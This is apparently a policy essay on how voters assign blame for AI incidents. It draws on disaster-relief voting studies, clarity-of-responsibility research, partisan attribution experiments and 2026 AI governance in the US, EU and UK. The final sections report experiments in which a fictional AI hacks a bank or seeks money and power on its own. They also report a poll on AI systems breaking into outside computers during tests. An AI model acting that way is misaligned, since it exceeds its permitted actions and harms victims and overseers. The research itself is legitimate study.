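Bechtel and Mannino found that the median American gave 48 per cent of the $100 million to preparedness and the rest to relief. The federal government spent about 30 times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, so even this split would be a large shift towards preparedness. They then told a random third of their respondents that more investment beforehand could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness from about $44 million to $50 million. Telling another third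 about the kinds of relief governments can offer had no effect, which suggests that people already had relief in mind.

Bechtel and Mannino found that living through a disaster had no consistent effect on support for prevention, whether they measured experience by people's own accounts or by damage records for their counties. People evidently do not conclude from a flood that a levee would have been cheaper. This is encouraging for AI in one respect, because people may not need to experience an incident before they support preventing one. But someone has to give them the information, and support rose by a modest 13 per cent after people read a strikingly favourable example.

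In *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) ran a survey experiment with state legislators and the public, and found the public as interested in preparedness as in relief. Legislators responded to what they believed voters wanted but remained more willing to spend on relief, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*. Telling voters what past disasters had cost their state could also make them more supportive of preparedness, even without a forecast of future damage, but no state has a comparable record of losses from AI.

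The strongest challenge to Healy and Malhotra comes from Gilens, Mendelberg and Short's *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). The researchers surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and followed up in 2023. When people had to choose, 69 per cent preferred prevention and 20 per cent relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). A majority wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes, and support held up after people heard arguments against it. The researchers also examined referendums on disaster measures and concluded that people vote in line with these opinions.

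Both sets of findings can be right. In a referendum people vote directly on a levee, while in a presidential election they choose between two candidates on hundreds of issues, and few voters will know what either did about levees. In 2006, 64 per cent of California voters approved Proposition 1E, a $4.1 billion bond for flood control. Its supporters cited Katrina in their ballot argument, and it won easily even in Los Angeles and Orange Counties, which stood to gain little directly.

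Politicians can also make prevention visible. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency ran a programme called Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in vote share for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways. If the effect is real, a government could earn credit for AI safety by involving hospitals, schools and town councils, so that local people can see the work.

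Visible prevention could also make voters suspicious. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research by Talbot Andrews and colleagues on how voters lose trust in prevention policies when they know leaders can benefit personally. A testing rule that happened to favour a donor's AI company could raise the same doubts.

Most of this research concerns public spending, but preventing AI incidents depends largely on regulating companies, which voters may treat differently. *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability* reports that members of Congress became more likely to support environmental regulation in the year after a hurricane hit their district, and that this shift was associated with losing votes at later elections. The shift occurred mainly among members with safe seats, who could lose some votes and still win.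 Environmental regulation does little to protect a particular district from the next hurricane, so voters may not penalize support for AI rules that benefit them more directly.

### What relief would mean after an AI incident

Some AI incidents would cause damage that a government could repair in familiar ways. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid, the government could send engineers, open shelters and compensate businesses. Voters could judge the speed and competence of its response, as they did after Hurricane Katrina. Good preparation would improve that response, so voters might indirectly give some credit for prevention.

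When a government's own system has falsely accused people of fraud, relief means repaying them, cancelling their debts and compensating them. These are direct payments to individuals, the kind of relief that won votes in Healy and Malhotra's data. But the recipients know that the government harmed them, and none of the disaster studies covers a government repairing harm it caused. At $27,000 per vote, $1 billion in compensation would also win only about 37,000 votes in an electorate of 100 million.

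If a commercial product kills people, the company usually pays through a settlement or court judgment, so the government has little to hand out. If a model escapes during testing and does little damage, there may be no victims to compensate. In either case, the government can still investigate, order the company to stop, or hold public hearings. The governors who gained votes from requests for aid that were refused are some evidence that voters reward visible effort even when it fails. But those governors were asking for money for people with flooded homes, and an inquiry into an AI laboratory offers most voters nothing so concrete.

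Payments to people who lose their jobs to AI would be more like disaster relief, because they would go directly to many voters. But Schröder had one dramatic week to respond to the Elbe flood, shortly before an election, while layoffs would accumulate over several years and under more than one government.

The American evidence on disaster declarations also depends on a procedure that voters can follow, in which a governor requests a declaration and the president approves or refuses it. An AI incident that destroys no property may never trigger that procedure. Voters would then have no request or refusal to judge, and would have to work out which official could have helped.

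## When is it clear enough who was in charge for votes to follow?

When a governor asks for disaster aid and a president refuses it, voters can easily see who did what. In most areas of policy, they have to work out for themselves who could have acted, and that is harder in some countries than in others. Governments tend to lose votes in bad economic times, but studies that compared countries found this effect only in some places and years. In 1993 the political scientists Bingham Powell and Guy Whitten proposed that this was because voters hold a government responsible for the economy only as far as it seems to have unified control of policy.

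They did not ask voters who they thought was in charge. Instead they scored political systems on five features:

- whether parties are cohesive, so that their legislators vote together;
- whether opposition parties chair some of the legislature's committees;
- how strong the opposition is in a second chamber;
- whether governments often lack a majority;
- whether parties often govern in coalition.

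A disciplined party that governs alone with a majority has nobody to share the blame with, while a minority coalition can blame its partners, the opposition or the upper house. Powell and Whitten rated countries such as Britain, Canada and New Zealand high in clarity of responsibility, and countries such as Italy, Germany and the Netherlands low. Voters held governments responsible for the economy only in the high-clarity countries.

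Raymond Duch and Randolph Stevenson later worked out why a sensible voter might behave like this, as Larsen's dissertation *Power Reveals* (2017) recounts. In a simple version of their reasoning, the economy does better or worse than expected by y = c + x, where c is the government's contribution and x is everything else. If c and x vary independently, with variances C and X, the voter's best estimate of c is y × C / (C + X). When the two variances are equal, the voter should credit or blame the government for half of the surprise. When X is nine times C, the government's share falls to a tenth.

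### How well the hypothesis has held up

*Divided We Fall* (2009) repeated the test on 145 elections in 17 parliamentary democracies between 1965 and 1997, using Powell and Whitten's grouping of countries. Unemployment reduced governing parties' vote share in the high-clarity countries and had no detectable effect in the others. In Ireland in 1987, when unemployment was 16.8 per cent, the estimates imply that it reduced the government's vote share by about 9 points, with a plausible range of 4 to 15.

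The article's main argument was that discontented voters also need an alternative to vote for, so they should punish a government more heavily when the opposition is united. Its estimates support this less well than they seem to. In the high-clarity countries, each point of unemployment was estimated to reduce the government's vote by 0.42 points when there was a single opposition party and by 0.59 points when there were three of equal size, the reverse of the prediction. The larger estimate was too uncertain to be statistically significant, and the article treated that as evidence of no effect.

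Much of this research has the same weakness. It analyses two groups of countries separately and doesn't test the difference between them. Suppose one group shows a loss of 0.5 points and another a loss of 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first loss is significant, but the difference between the groups is 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.28, which could easily be chance. Dassonneville and Lewis-Beck (2017), in *Rules, Institutions and the Economic Vote*, criticised earlier work for analysing the groups separately. They analysed many elections together and found that neither institutional rules nor the distribution of power significantly changed the overall effect of economic growth on the vote.

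Much earlier, Royed, Leyden and Borrelli (2000), in *Is ‘Clarity of Responsibility’ Important for Economic Voting?*, had retested Powell and Whitten's hypothesis and failed to confirm it. They used other indicators of the same five features and added more recent elections, so the original result may have depended on how Powell and Whitten measured clarity and which years they covered.

One possible reason is that the five features mix two kinds of clarity. In *Clarity of responsibility*, Hobolt, Tilley and Banducci (2013) separated institutional clarity, which depends on how far the constitution disperses power, from government clarity, which depends on how cohesive the government of the day is. In surveys from 27 European countries, voters' judgements of the economy and public services affected their votes more when there was an identifiable, cohesive incumbent. The formal rules had no direct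 effect. This fits an earlier finding by Nadeau, Niemi and Yoshinaka (2002), in *A cross-national analysis of economic voting*, who followed eight European countries over 16 years and found that clarity varied substantially within a country over time.

Surveys may overstate the effect of clear responsibility. Larsen describes an argument by Parker-Stephen that when responsibility is clear, party supporters have more reason to see the economy as their side would like it to be. The government's supporters then call the economy good and its opponents call it bad, so the link between economic judgements and votes looks stronger even though no one has changed their mind. Studies that use official statistics and election results avoid this problem, but they include the ones that had the most difficulty confirming the hypothesis.

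Larsen also points out that countries do not get their institutions at random, so differences between them may have other causes. A Danish reform allows a cleaner comparison because it gave only some mayors more responsibility for unemployment services. Voters evidently noticed the change, and at later elections they held those mayors more accountable for unemployment services but no more accountable for anything else. If voters elsewhere respond the same way, a law that put one office in charge of AI would shift blame for AI incidents towards that office without changing how voters judged it on other issues.

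Power can also be divided between levels of government, as in federations and the European Union. *A research note on accountability and institutional clarity* (2022) found that this weakens the link between performance and votes, as sharing power within one level does, and that the effect differs between policy areas. An average for a whole country may therefore be a poor guide to AI, because levels of government may divide power over AI quite differently from power over taxes.

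### From the economy to AI

Almost all of this research is about the economy, which most voters already assume is the government's responsibility. Clarity about who was in charge therefore only determines which politicians they hold responsible. With AI, voters may doubt that any government is responsible for the failure of a private company's product.

Some evidence comes from outside the economy. Hobolt and colleagues found the pattern for public services, and Larsen cites work showing that voters punish corruption more severely when responsibility is clear. De Vries, Edwards and Tillman (2011) found in *Clarity of Responsibility Beyond the Pocketbook* that voters' views on European integration affected their national vote more where domestic responsibility was clear. But governments themselves run public services, commit the corruption and negotiate the treaties. This evidence would therefore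 apply best to an incident in which a government's own AI system harms people, and least to an accident in a company's laboratory.

Voters might still learn that AI is a government's responsibility without studying the law. Larsen suggests that the media report more on the outcomes that governments control, and that voters infer from the coverage what politicians can affect. If so, a public agency with the power to stop a model's release would have its decisions covered before any incident. A voluntary arrangement produces fewer decisions to report.

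### The United States

As of December 2026, Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, so the president has acted by executive order. In June, President Trump asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the government has no authority under it to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had still not published it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so voters could not look up what the government had undertaken to test.

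Later that month the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Someone who thinks that preference led to an incident can identify a person to blame.

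Federal agencies have firmer powers over some products. The Food and Drug Administration decides whether many medical AI tools can go on sale, and the road safety agency can order a recall of self-driving cars. The president appoints the heads of both agencies. States regulate too, as California does with SB 53.

The federal government has spent a year trying to override such state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the steps:

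- In December 2025 an executive order told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

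None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws. Colorado nevertheless replaced its 2024 AI Act in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. The new law relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC says it drops many safety and testing requirements. A Coloradan harmed by an untested system could blame the governor who signed the replacement or the federal government, which was suing the state at the time.

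The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would settle part of the dispute. Its sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. In November Trahan called instead for a federal "floor", under which stricter state laws would survive.

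If Congress barred states from regulating AI developers, voters would know that any gap in the rules was Washington's fault. A federal minimum that states were free to exceed could protect people better, but after an incident it would let federal and state politicians blame each other for not doing more.

For now, an American voter could reasonably hold the president to account for relying on voluntary testing and for attacking state laws before a federal one existed. A governor is responsible for the state's own rules and for the AI systems the state itself uses. Members of Congress share responsibility for not passing a federal law, but each has only one of 535 votes. A member who sponsored a bill that failed deserves less blame than one who blocked it.

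### The European Union

In the EU, legal responsibility for overseeing AI is clearer than political responsibility. The European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

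The AI Act takes effect in stages. Its bans on certain practices, such as social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The main rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but in May Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. If a hiring system does serious harm in 2027, voters could fairly attribute the delay to the Commission that proposed it, the members of the European Parliament who voted for it and the national governments that agreed to it.

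Voters don't elect the Commission directly. The European Parliament approves its president and can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, and citizens next elect that parliament in 2029. Voters have more direct control over their national government, which appoints and funds the national authorities, runs public services that use AI, and votes on EU law. They can reasonably hold it to account for weak supervision at home, but it has much less control over how the Commission treats a large American developer. De Vries and colleagues' finding suggests that a failure of EU policy would hurt a government more where one party plainly runs the country than where a coalition governs, even though both governments had the same say in Brussels.

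Coalitions govern many member states, and the party whose minister handles AI may be a junior partner. Voters usually direct most of their punishment for a bad economy at the prime minister's party. The finance minister's party receives a larger share when the coalition has clearly divided policy areas between parties, and the same could happen after an AI incident to a party that has claimed digital policy as its area.

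### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI law. Existing regulators apply their own rules to AI, so the medicines regulator covers medical software, the data protection regulator covers personal data, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers banks. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and cannot stop a release.

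This spreads the work among many bodies, but voters can still trace responsibility to the government. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can give the institute new powers or rewrite a regulator's duties without the opposition's support. Larsen gives the example of a prime minister who can rely on that majority in a crisis and a US president who has to bargain with both houses of Congress. A British voter who thinks the rules were too weak can reasonably blame the governing party, whichever regulator was in charge. Health services are an exception, since the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own. Ministers may also say that an independent regulator made the decision, a defence that works better in some cases than others.

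| | Who can stop a dangerous frontier model? | Who supervises AI in hospitals? | Whom could a voter reasonably hold to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nobody has a general power to block a release; California requires reports | The Food and Drug Administration for devices; states for much of medical practice | The president for federal policy; governors for state rules |
| European Union | The Commission, for models on the EU market | National authorities | The national government; the Commission only through the European Parliament |
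| United Kingdom | Nobody has a general power to block a release; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | The medicines regulator; four separate health services | The governing party at Westminster; devolved governments for their own health services |

### When the model comes from abroad

Suppose criminals use an American model to shut down hospitals in Denmark. The Danish government did not license the model and could not have tested it in the developer's laboratory. In Duch and Stevenson's terms, outside forces account for most of the variation in harm, so a careful Danish voter would blame the government for only a small part of the harm. Similarly, Larsen reviews studies which found that voters in countries more exposed to world markets judge their governments less by the economy.

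That small part still matters, because Danish officials decided whether hospitals had backups. But the government can blame the criminals and a foreign company at little risk to itself, unless neighbouring countries kept their hospitals open under the same attack.

The US government has the most power over the developer and could have prevented the attack, but Danes cannot vote in US elections, and Americans, who were not harmed, have little reason to punish their president for it. Danes have some influence through the EU, because the Commission can act against a foreign company that sells its model in Europe, but they elect only a few members of the European Parliament, which oversees the Commission. If the model had escaped from a test and was never on the European market, even the Commission's power would be doubtful.

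British voters would be in a similar position, except that the Commission would not be involved. They could blame their government for placing no requirements on foreign developers who sell in Britain, but only if they believed that a medium-sized country could impose such rules and that companies would obey them instead of leaving. Knowing who governs does little to help voters assign blame if they cannot tell what the government could have achieved.

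### When rival parties share power

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 while a Republican remains president, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). An incident in December 2026 would fall under a unified Republican government, and one in February 2027 under a divided government, though the law might be the same on both dates. Voters who consider only who holds office when the harm happens would judge the two incidents differently, while those who ask who made the rules would treat them alike.

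Powell and Whitten's approach predicts that divided government protects incumbents, because each party can accuse the other of blocking action. An essay in The American Prospect (1992) argued that in American politics each branch spends its effort embarrassing the other until the public has contempt for both. After an AI incident, Congress could hold hearings about what the White House knew, and the White House could answer that Congress had never sent it a bill. The essay did not test its argument, but if it is right, both parties would lose standing instead of being protected, even if neither lost many votes to the other.

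The evidence for either prediction is thin because most tests of clarity cover parliamentary systems. *Divided We Fall* left out the United States because it does not have one. Valdini and Lewis-Beck (2018), in *Economic Voting in Latin America*, studied presidential elections in 18 countries and found that the European idea of clarity fits them badly. In these systems, it makes more sense to ask how clearly voters can see the individual in power than the governing party. An American president who had personally announced the AI policy would be hard to miss even under divided government. But Trump cannot run again in 2028, and the next Republican candidate may have opposed the policy.

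Open conflict can also make responsibility clearer. *When Marriage Gets Hard*, a study of coalition governments, found that voters punished governing parties more for a bad economy when the partners quarrelled in public, because the quarrel showed what each had done. When the partners avoided public conflict, voters' poor opinion of the economy had little effect on how they voted. Unlike coalition partners, a president and a hostile Congress have not chosen to govern together, but their fights can also reveal where each side stands.

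If Congress passed a bill requiring safety tests, the president vetoed it and an untested model then caused a disaster, voters would know who had stopped the bill. If the same bill failed quietly in negotiations over preemption, with each party blaming the other's demands, most voters would not know whom to believe. Telling people which official had which job helped them assign blame in experiments about Hurricane Katrina, but after failed negotiations they would need to know who had refused which compromise. Many would probably side with the party they already supported.

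## How far does party loyalty decide who is blamed?

Voters who cannot tell which official failed may blame the party they dislike. Political scientists use the term selective attribution for people's tendency to credit their own party for good outcomes and blame its opponents for bad ones. *It's their fault* describes two surveys, taken before the US presidential elections of 2016 and 2020, in which people did this for a wide range of outcomes, including economic growth and rising inequality. If voters assigned blame only in this way, a government would lose almost no votes after a serious AI incident, because only its existing opponents would blame it.

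### Party labels and job titles after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina is a good test because both parties had officials to defend. The president was a Republican, while the governor of Louisiana and the mayor of New Orleans were Democrats. For *Assigning Blame* (2006), Malhotra and Kuo asked 397 adults across the country in May 2006, nine months after the storm, to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and damage in New Orleans. Some people, chosen at random, saw each official's party, others saw job titles, and others saw both.

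Party labels led people to blame officials of the other party, while job titles led them to judge officials more by what each had been responsible for. This is probably because a party label doesn't show whether an official could have ordered an evacuation or sent supplies, so people who have only the label must rely on their opinion of the party.

The party labels mattered less than this may suggest. Bullock's *Online Appendix to "Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate"* (2011) reports that they affected blame in only five of 14 cases, and had even weaker effects when people also saw job titles. But Malhotra and Kuo's experiment was small and could easily have missed modest effects. Even if there were only three versions of the list, about 130 people would have seen each one, perhaps half from each party.

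Ranking also means that moving one official up the list moves another down, so the results show how people divided blame among officials but not how much they blamed government as a whole. The list contained no private company, which would be an obvious candidate for blame after an AI incident.

Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, found that Republicans and Democrats changed their judgements in the same direction when they learned the officials' jobs. The parties hold different views of what the federal government should do, so learning that one official worked for Washington and another for the state might have made them disagree more about whom to blame. The result is encouraging for AI, because Washington and the states are fighting over who should regulate it, and voters may be able to follow the division of powers without dividing along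 party lines.

### Officials whose jobs mattered on September 11

An official's job can also make party bias stronger. Healy, Kuo and Malhotra (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Blame Attribution*, studied blame for the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a February 2007 survey, Malhotra and Kuo asked 1,015 American adults how responsible three officials were for leaving the country vulnerable: CIA director George Tenet, FBI director Louis Freeh, and Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

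Healy and colleagues asked about officials whom presidents of both parties had nominated at different times, so the researchers could truthfully link the same person to either party. In the Katrina experiment, researchers could only show or hide an official's party. Healy and colleagues found that party bias was strongest for officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks.

This can be reconciled with the Katrina result if people use job titles mainly to decide whom not to blame. Hardly anyone would blame a central banker for a terrorist attack, whoever had appointed them. An intelligence chief could have done something, so people can disagree about how badly the chief failed, and party loyalty influences their judgement. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, knowing who did what might lead people to clear the head of the road safety agency entirely, but it would not make their judgements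 of the president less partisan.

### Agreeing on the facts but not on the blame

Party loyalty can influence blame even when people agree about what happened. *Appendix to An Outbreak of Selective Attribution* (Graham and Singh, 2023) reports surveys of about 600 Americans on each of six Sundays from 8 March to 12 April 2020. Over those weeks, confirmed COVID-19 cases in the United States rose from about 500 to more than 500,000. Democrats and Republicans gave similar estimates of cases and deaths. Republicans felt less threatened throughout, but worry rose by about the same amount in both parties.

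On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' blame of President Trump grew from 0.33 to about 0.47 in five weeks. Democrats' blame started at about 0.51 and rose by 0.044 a week, while Republicans' blame started at about 0.17 and rose by 0.016 a week. Democrats also blamed government agencies more than Republicans did, but that gap did not grow significantly.

These surveys cannot show whether people reached their own conclusions or copied their party's leaders. Graham and Singh therefore ran three experiments in which people read either encouraging or discouraging facts about the pandemic, such as the number of deaths and the supply of tests. The passages did not mention the government or any politician. The table shows how many points higher people's ratings were after good news than after bad news, on a 100-point scale.

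| Experiment | Rating of how well the country was doing | Rating of how responsible the president was |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020, under Trump | Democrats +17, Republicans +16 | Democrats −7, Republicans +6 |
| October 2020, under Trump | Democrats +17, Republicans +18 | Democrats −6, Republicans +10 |
| December 2021, under Biden | Democrats +14, Republicans +13 | Democrats +3, Republicans −4 |

Democrats and Republicans accepted the facts but drew opposite conclusions about the president, and their conclusions reversed when Biden replaced Trump. The participants came from an online labour platform and were not a representative sample, but the same pattern appeared in both 2020 and 2021.

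The same happened in Britain, where Labour governed alone and responsibility was unusually clear. Tilley and Hobolt, in *Is the Government to Blame?*, ran four experiments in January 2009, each with 1,500 to 2,000 people. In one, people read that the British economy was doing either considerably better or considerably worse than most others, then rated the government's responsibility for it from 0 to 10. Supporters of opposition parties gave ratings 1.4 points higher than Labour supporters did after the good news and 2.2 points higher after the bad news. On healthcare, opposition supporters held the government more responsible than Labour supporters did after bad news, and less responsible after good news.

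Tilley and Hobolt also reversed the test, telling people whether the government was responsible and then asking how things were going. Partisans adjusted their views of the economy slightly and their views of healthcare not at all. Party loyalty therefore affected whom people held responsible more than how well they thought things had gone. People more interested in politics shifted responsibility more to suit their party, so close attention to an AI incident would not by itself make voters fairer.

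### Bias, or different beliefs about competence?

The usual explanation for selective attribution is motivated reasoning, in which people adjust their judgement so they can think well of their own side. Graham and Singh argue instead that people reason from what they already believe about a politician's competence.

Two voters can consider the same evidence, reason correctly, and still disagree about whether a president's policy determined the harm from an AI incident, because one trusts the president and the other does not. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down hospitals. Both voters start with a 0.5 probability that the president's policy, rather than outside forces, determined how much harm it did, and both think serious harm had a 0.5 chance if outside forces were decisive. The voter who trusts the president thinks serious harm had only a 0.2 chance if the policy was decisive. After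 serious harm, this voter's probability that the policy was decisive falls to 0.10 / 0.35, or about 0.29. The voter who distrusts the president puts the chance of serious harm under a decisive policy at 0.8, so this voter's probability rises to 0.40 / 0.65, or about 0.62.

In the second and third experiments, Graham and Singh measured how strongly people identified with a party and how competent they thought the president was. Beliefs about the president's competence predicted selective attribution even after the researchers controlled for party identity, while party identity predicted almost nothing once they controlled for those beliefs. In the third experiment, they told randomly chosen participants to consider the questions even-handedly and expect to justify their answers. Similar instructions have reduced motivated reasoning in other studies, but they made no difference here.

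Graham and Singh also cite cases in which party loyalty and perceived competence diverged. In 1998, 67 per cent of Republicans approved of how President Clinton, a Democrat, handled the economy, and Republicans who thought the economy was doing well tended to give him more credit. In Denmark, supporters of left-wing parties outside a centre-left coalition assigned responsibility much as the coalition's own supporters did, though they had no governing party of their own to protect.

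The evidence favours beliefs about competence over party loyalty as the explanation for blame, but those beliefs may themselves come from party loyalty. In the second experiment, the correlation between party identity and belief in Trump's competence was 0.75. A president's supporters would excuse the president after an AI incident under either explanation. But if they do so because they think the president is competent, repeated failures could change their minds, and opponents who respected the president on AI could assign less blame.

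### When the bias shrinks

Party bias is weaker among people without strong feelings about the parties. *The Policy Blame Game* (Jin, Cloudt and colleagues, 2022) surveyed more than 800 Americans in January 2021 about mask mandates and business restrictions. Governors had imposed these policies in some places and mayors in others, while some places had none. The more people disliked their local policy, the more they blamed whichever level of government the other party led. The roughly one quarter of respondents with the weakest preference for their own party did not show this pattern. This group probably includes many of the voters a government could lose over an AI incident.

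People also need to know an official's party to hold it against them. In the same survey, 94 per cent of respondents could name their governor's party, but only 73 per cent could name their mayor's. Probably few people know the politics of an agency head who approves medical software, though they can guess from who is president.

Partisan differences in blame may also narrow when both parties have a record of handling the problem. By December 2021, a Republican and a Democratic president had each led the response to COVID-19 for about the same length of time, and Republicans and Democrats rated the country's performance more similarly than they had before the 2020 election. Graham and Singh attribute this to the shared record.

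Neutral experts may reduce partisan bias less than one would hope. Lyons and Jaeger (2014), in *Who Do Voters Blame for Policy Failure?*, gave people a fictional state budget crisis and varied the parties of the main politicians, whether one party controlled the government, and what nonpartisan experts had concluded. People ignored the experts when their conclusions helped the other party, and blamed that party more when the experts agreed with them. Job titles may have reduced the bias more after Katrina because they only show who could have acted, whereas experts say who was at fault. An official inquiry into an AI incident might convince people of how the model failed but not of which politician to blame.

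### What would make blame for an AI incident partisan

The American parties are less divided over AI than over most issues. A Republican and a Democrat sponsor the FRONTIER Act, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Voters therefore have fewer fixed ideas about which party would handle AI better, though polls could show such ideas forming.

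The newness of AI as a political issue might not protect an incumbent from partisan blame. COVID-19 was a new problem too, yet Democrats already blamed Trump far more than Republicans did on 8 March 2020, when the United States had about 500 confirmed cases. Voters with no opinion about AI policy still have an opinion of the president, and may use it to judge an incident.

Blame would probably become more partisan if leaders took opposite sides. After Katrina, national politicians blamed the state government for the slow response, and they persuaded Republicans more than others. If the White House and a Democratic Congress blamed each other for an AI incident in 2027, each party's supporters would have someone in the other party to blame.

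A close tie between one party and the industry would have a similar effect, because blaming the company would also mean blaming its political allies. The Trump administration has its accord with the industry, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spent heavily on Trump's 2024 campaign. If an xAI model caused the harm, some Republicans might defend the company and some Democrats might blame the administration. But the industry also has ties to Democrats. Most of the largest American developers are based in California, where Democrats hold power and would have to explain their own rules.

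### What would keep blame cross-party

Supporters of different parties could agree on whom to blame if they focused on the developer, because a company without a clear party label gives them less reason to disagree along party lines. This agreement is most likely after a failure in the developer's own testing, when few voters would think of any official whose job was to prevent it. None of these experiments asked people to divide blame between politicians and a private company, so they cannot show how strongly party loyalty would affect judgements of a company.

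A foreign culprit might unite the parties too, though the pandemic suggests otherwise. In March 2020, Republicans blamed China for the pandemic more than Democrats did, and the gap widened over the next five weeks as Trump blamed China. If a Chinese model caused an incident in the United States, the two parties might start out equally angry at its developer and then divide over whether the president was using it as an excuse.

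People who disagree about blame could also still agree on what to do. In Bullock's experiments on health policy, people read a detailed news article about a bill. Changing the bill from an expansion of benefits to a cut moved their opinions by 21 to 28 per cent of the scale, while reversing the parties' positions moved them by 9 to 11 per cent. A specific proposal for compulsory testing might therefore win support from both parties' voters even if they disagreed about who caused the incident.

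In the first weeks of the pandemic, blame of Trump rose much less among Republicans than among Democrats, but the rise among Republicans could have lost him more votes, since few Democrats were going to vote for him anyway. Similarly, after an AI incident, a government may lose little from its opponents' fury but could lose a close election if its own supporters have mild doubts.

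## Whom do people blame when an AI system causes harm?

The experiments on party loyalty did not let people blame a company. The polling firm YouGov gave Britons that option in 2026, after reports that AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers during internal tests. Asked who bore the most responsibility, 56 per cent named the company that had built and deployed the system. Another 14 per cent named the individual researchers or engineers, 8 per cent named government or regulators, 7 per cent named the company whose computers the AI had entered, and 14 per cent did not know. The share naming the AI company was about the same in every age group, but people over 65 were more likely to name the engineers (21 per cent, against 10 to 14 per cent in other age groups).

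YouGov also asked which rules might prevent such incidents. Sixty-four per cent wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI systems cause, and 61 per cent wanted stricter government regulation of testing. Fewer supported independent audits before deployment (42 per cent) or industry self-regulation (24 per cent). Since 8 per cent named government as most responsible, at least 53 per cent wanted stricter regulation without mainly blaming the government.

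The poll was about a failure in the developer's own testing, with no user involved, and its wording did not distinguish building an AI system from deploying it. It therefore cannot show how people would divide blame between a developer and a hospital that bought its product, or between a developer and a criminal who used it. Several research teams have studied such cases by inventing an incident and varying who did what.

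### How much the AI system decided for itself

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. All of them read about a hack of hundreds of accounts at a fictional bank, which cost millions of dollars and involved a widely used AI system. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

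In the first experiment, with 50 people, a user asked the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decided by itself to rob a bank. Participants gave the AI 78 points of blame and the user 45. In explaining their ratings, they most often mentioned intent and foreseeability (26 per cent), the AI's autonomy (20 per cent) and the breaking of rules (18 per cent).

The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy. About 160 people read one of three versions:

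- Brown ordered the AI to hack the bank. He received 87 points of blame and the AI 47.
- Brown asked only for money, and the AI chose to hack the bank. He received 50 points and the AI 74.
- Brown merely mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided to seek money and power on its own account. He received 49 points and the AI 73.

Blame shifted from Brown to the AI when the AI chose the illegal method, but it shifted no further when the AI also chose the goal. If voters react the same way, they will blame an AI that commits a crime while carrying out an ordinary request about as much as one that seeks power for itself.

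The third experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. When the AI asked only for money and Brown chose to rob the bank, people gave Brown 94 points of blame and the AI 26. They had given the AI 74 points for the same choice when it did the hacking, so they blamed the human more than the machine. Carro and Lagnado recruited the two groups separately, and the later group was about seven years older on average, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

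In three studies reported in *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), 628 people judged incidents in driving, medicine and war in which a human and a machine had each acted independently. People gave more blame to whichever party had broken a rule, whether that party was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more people blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

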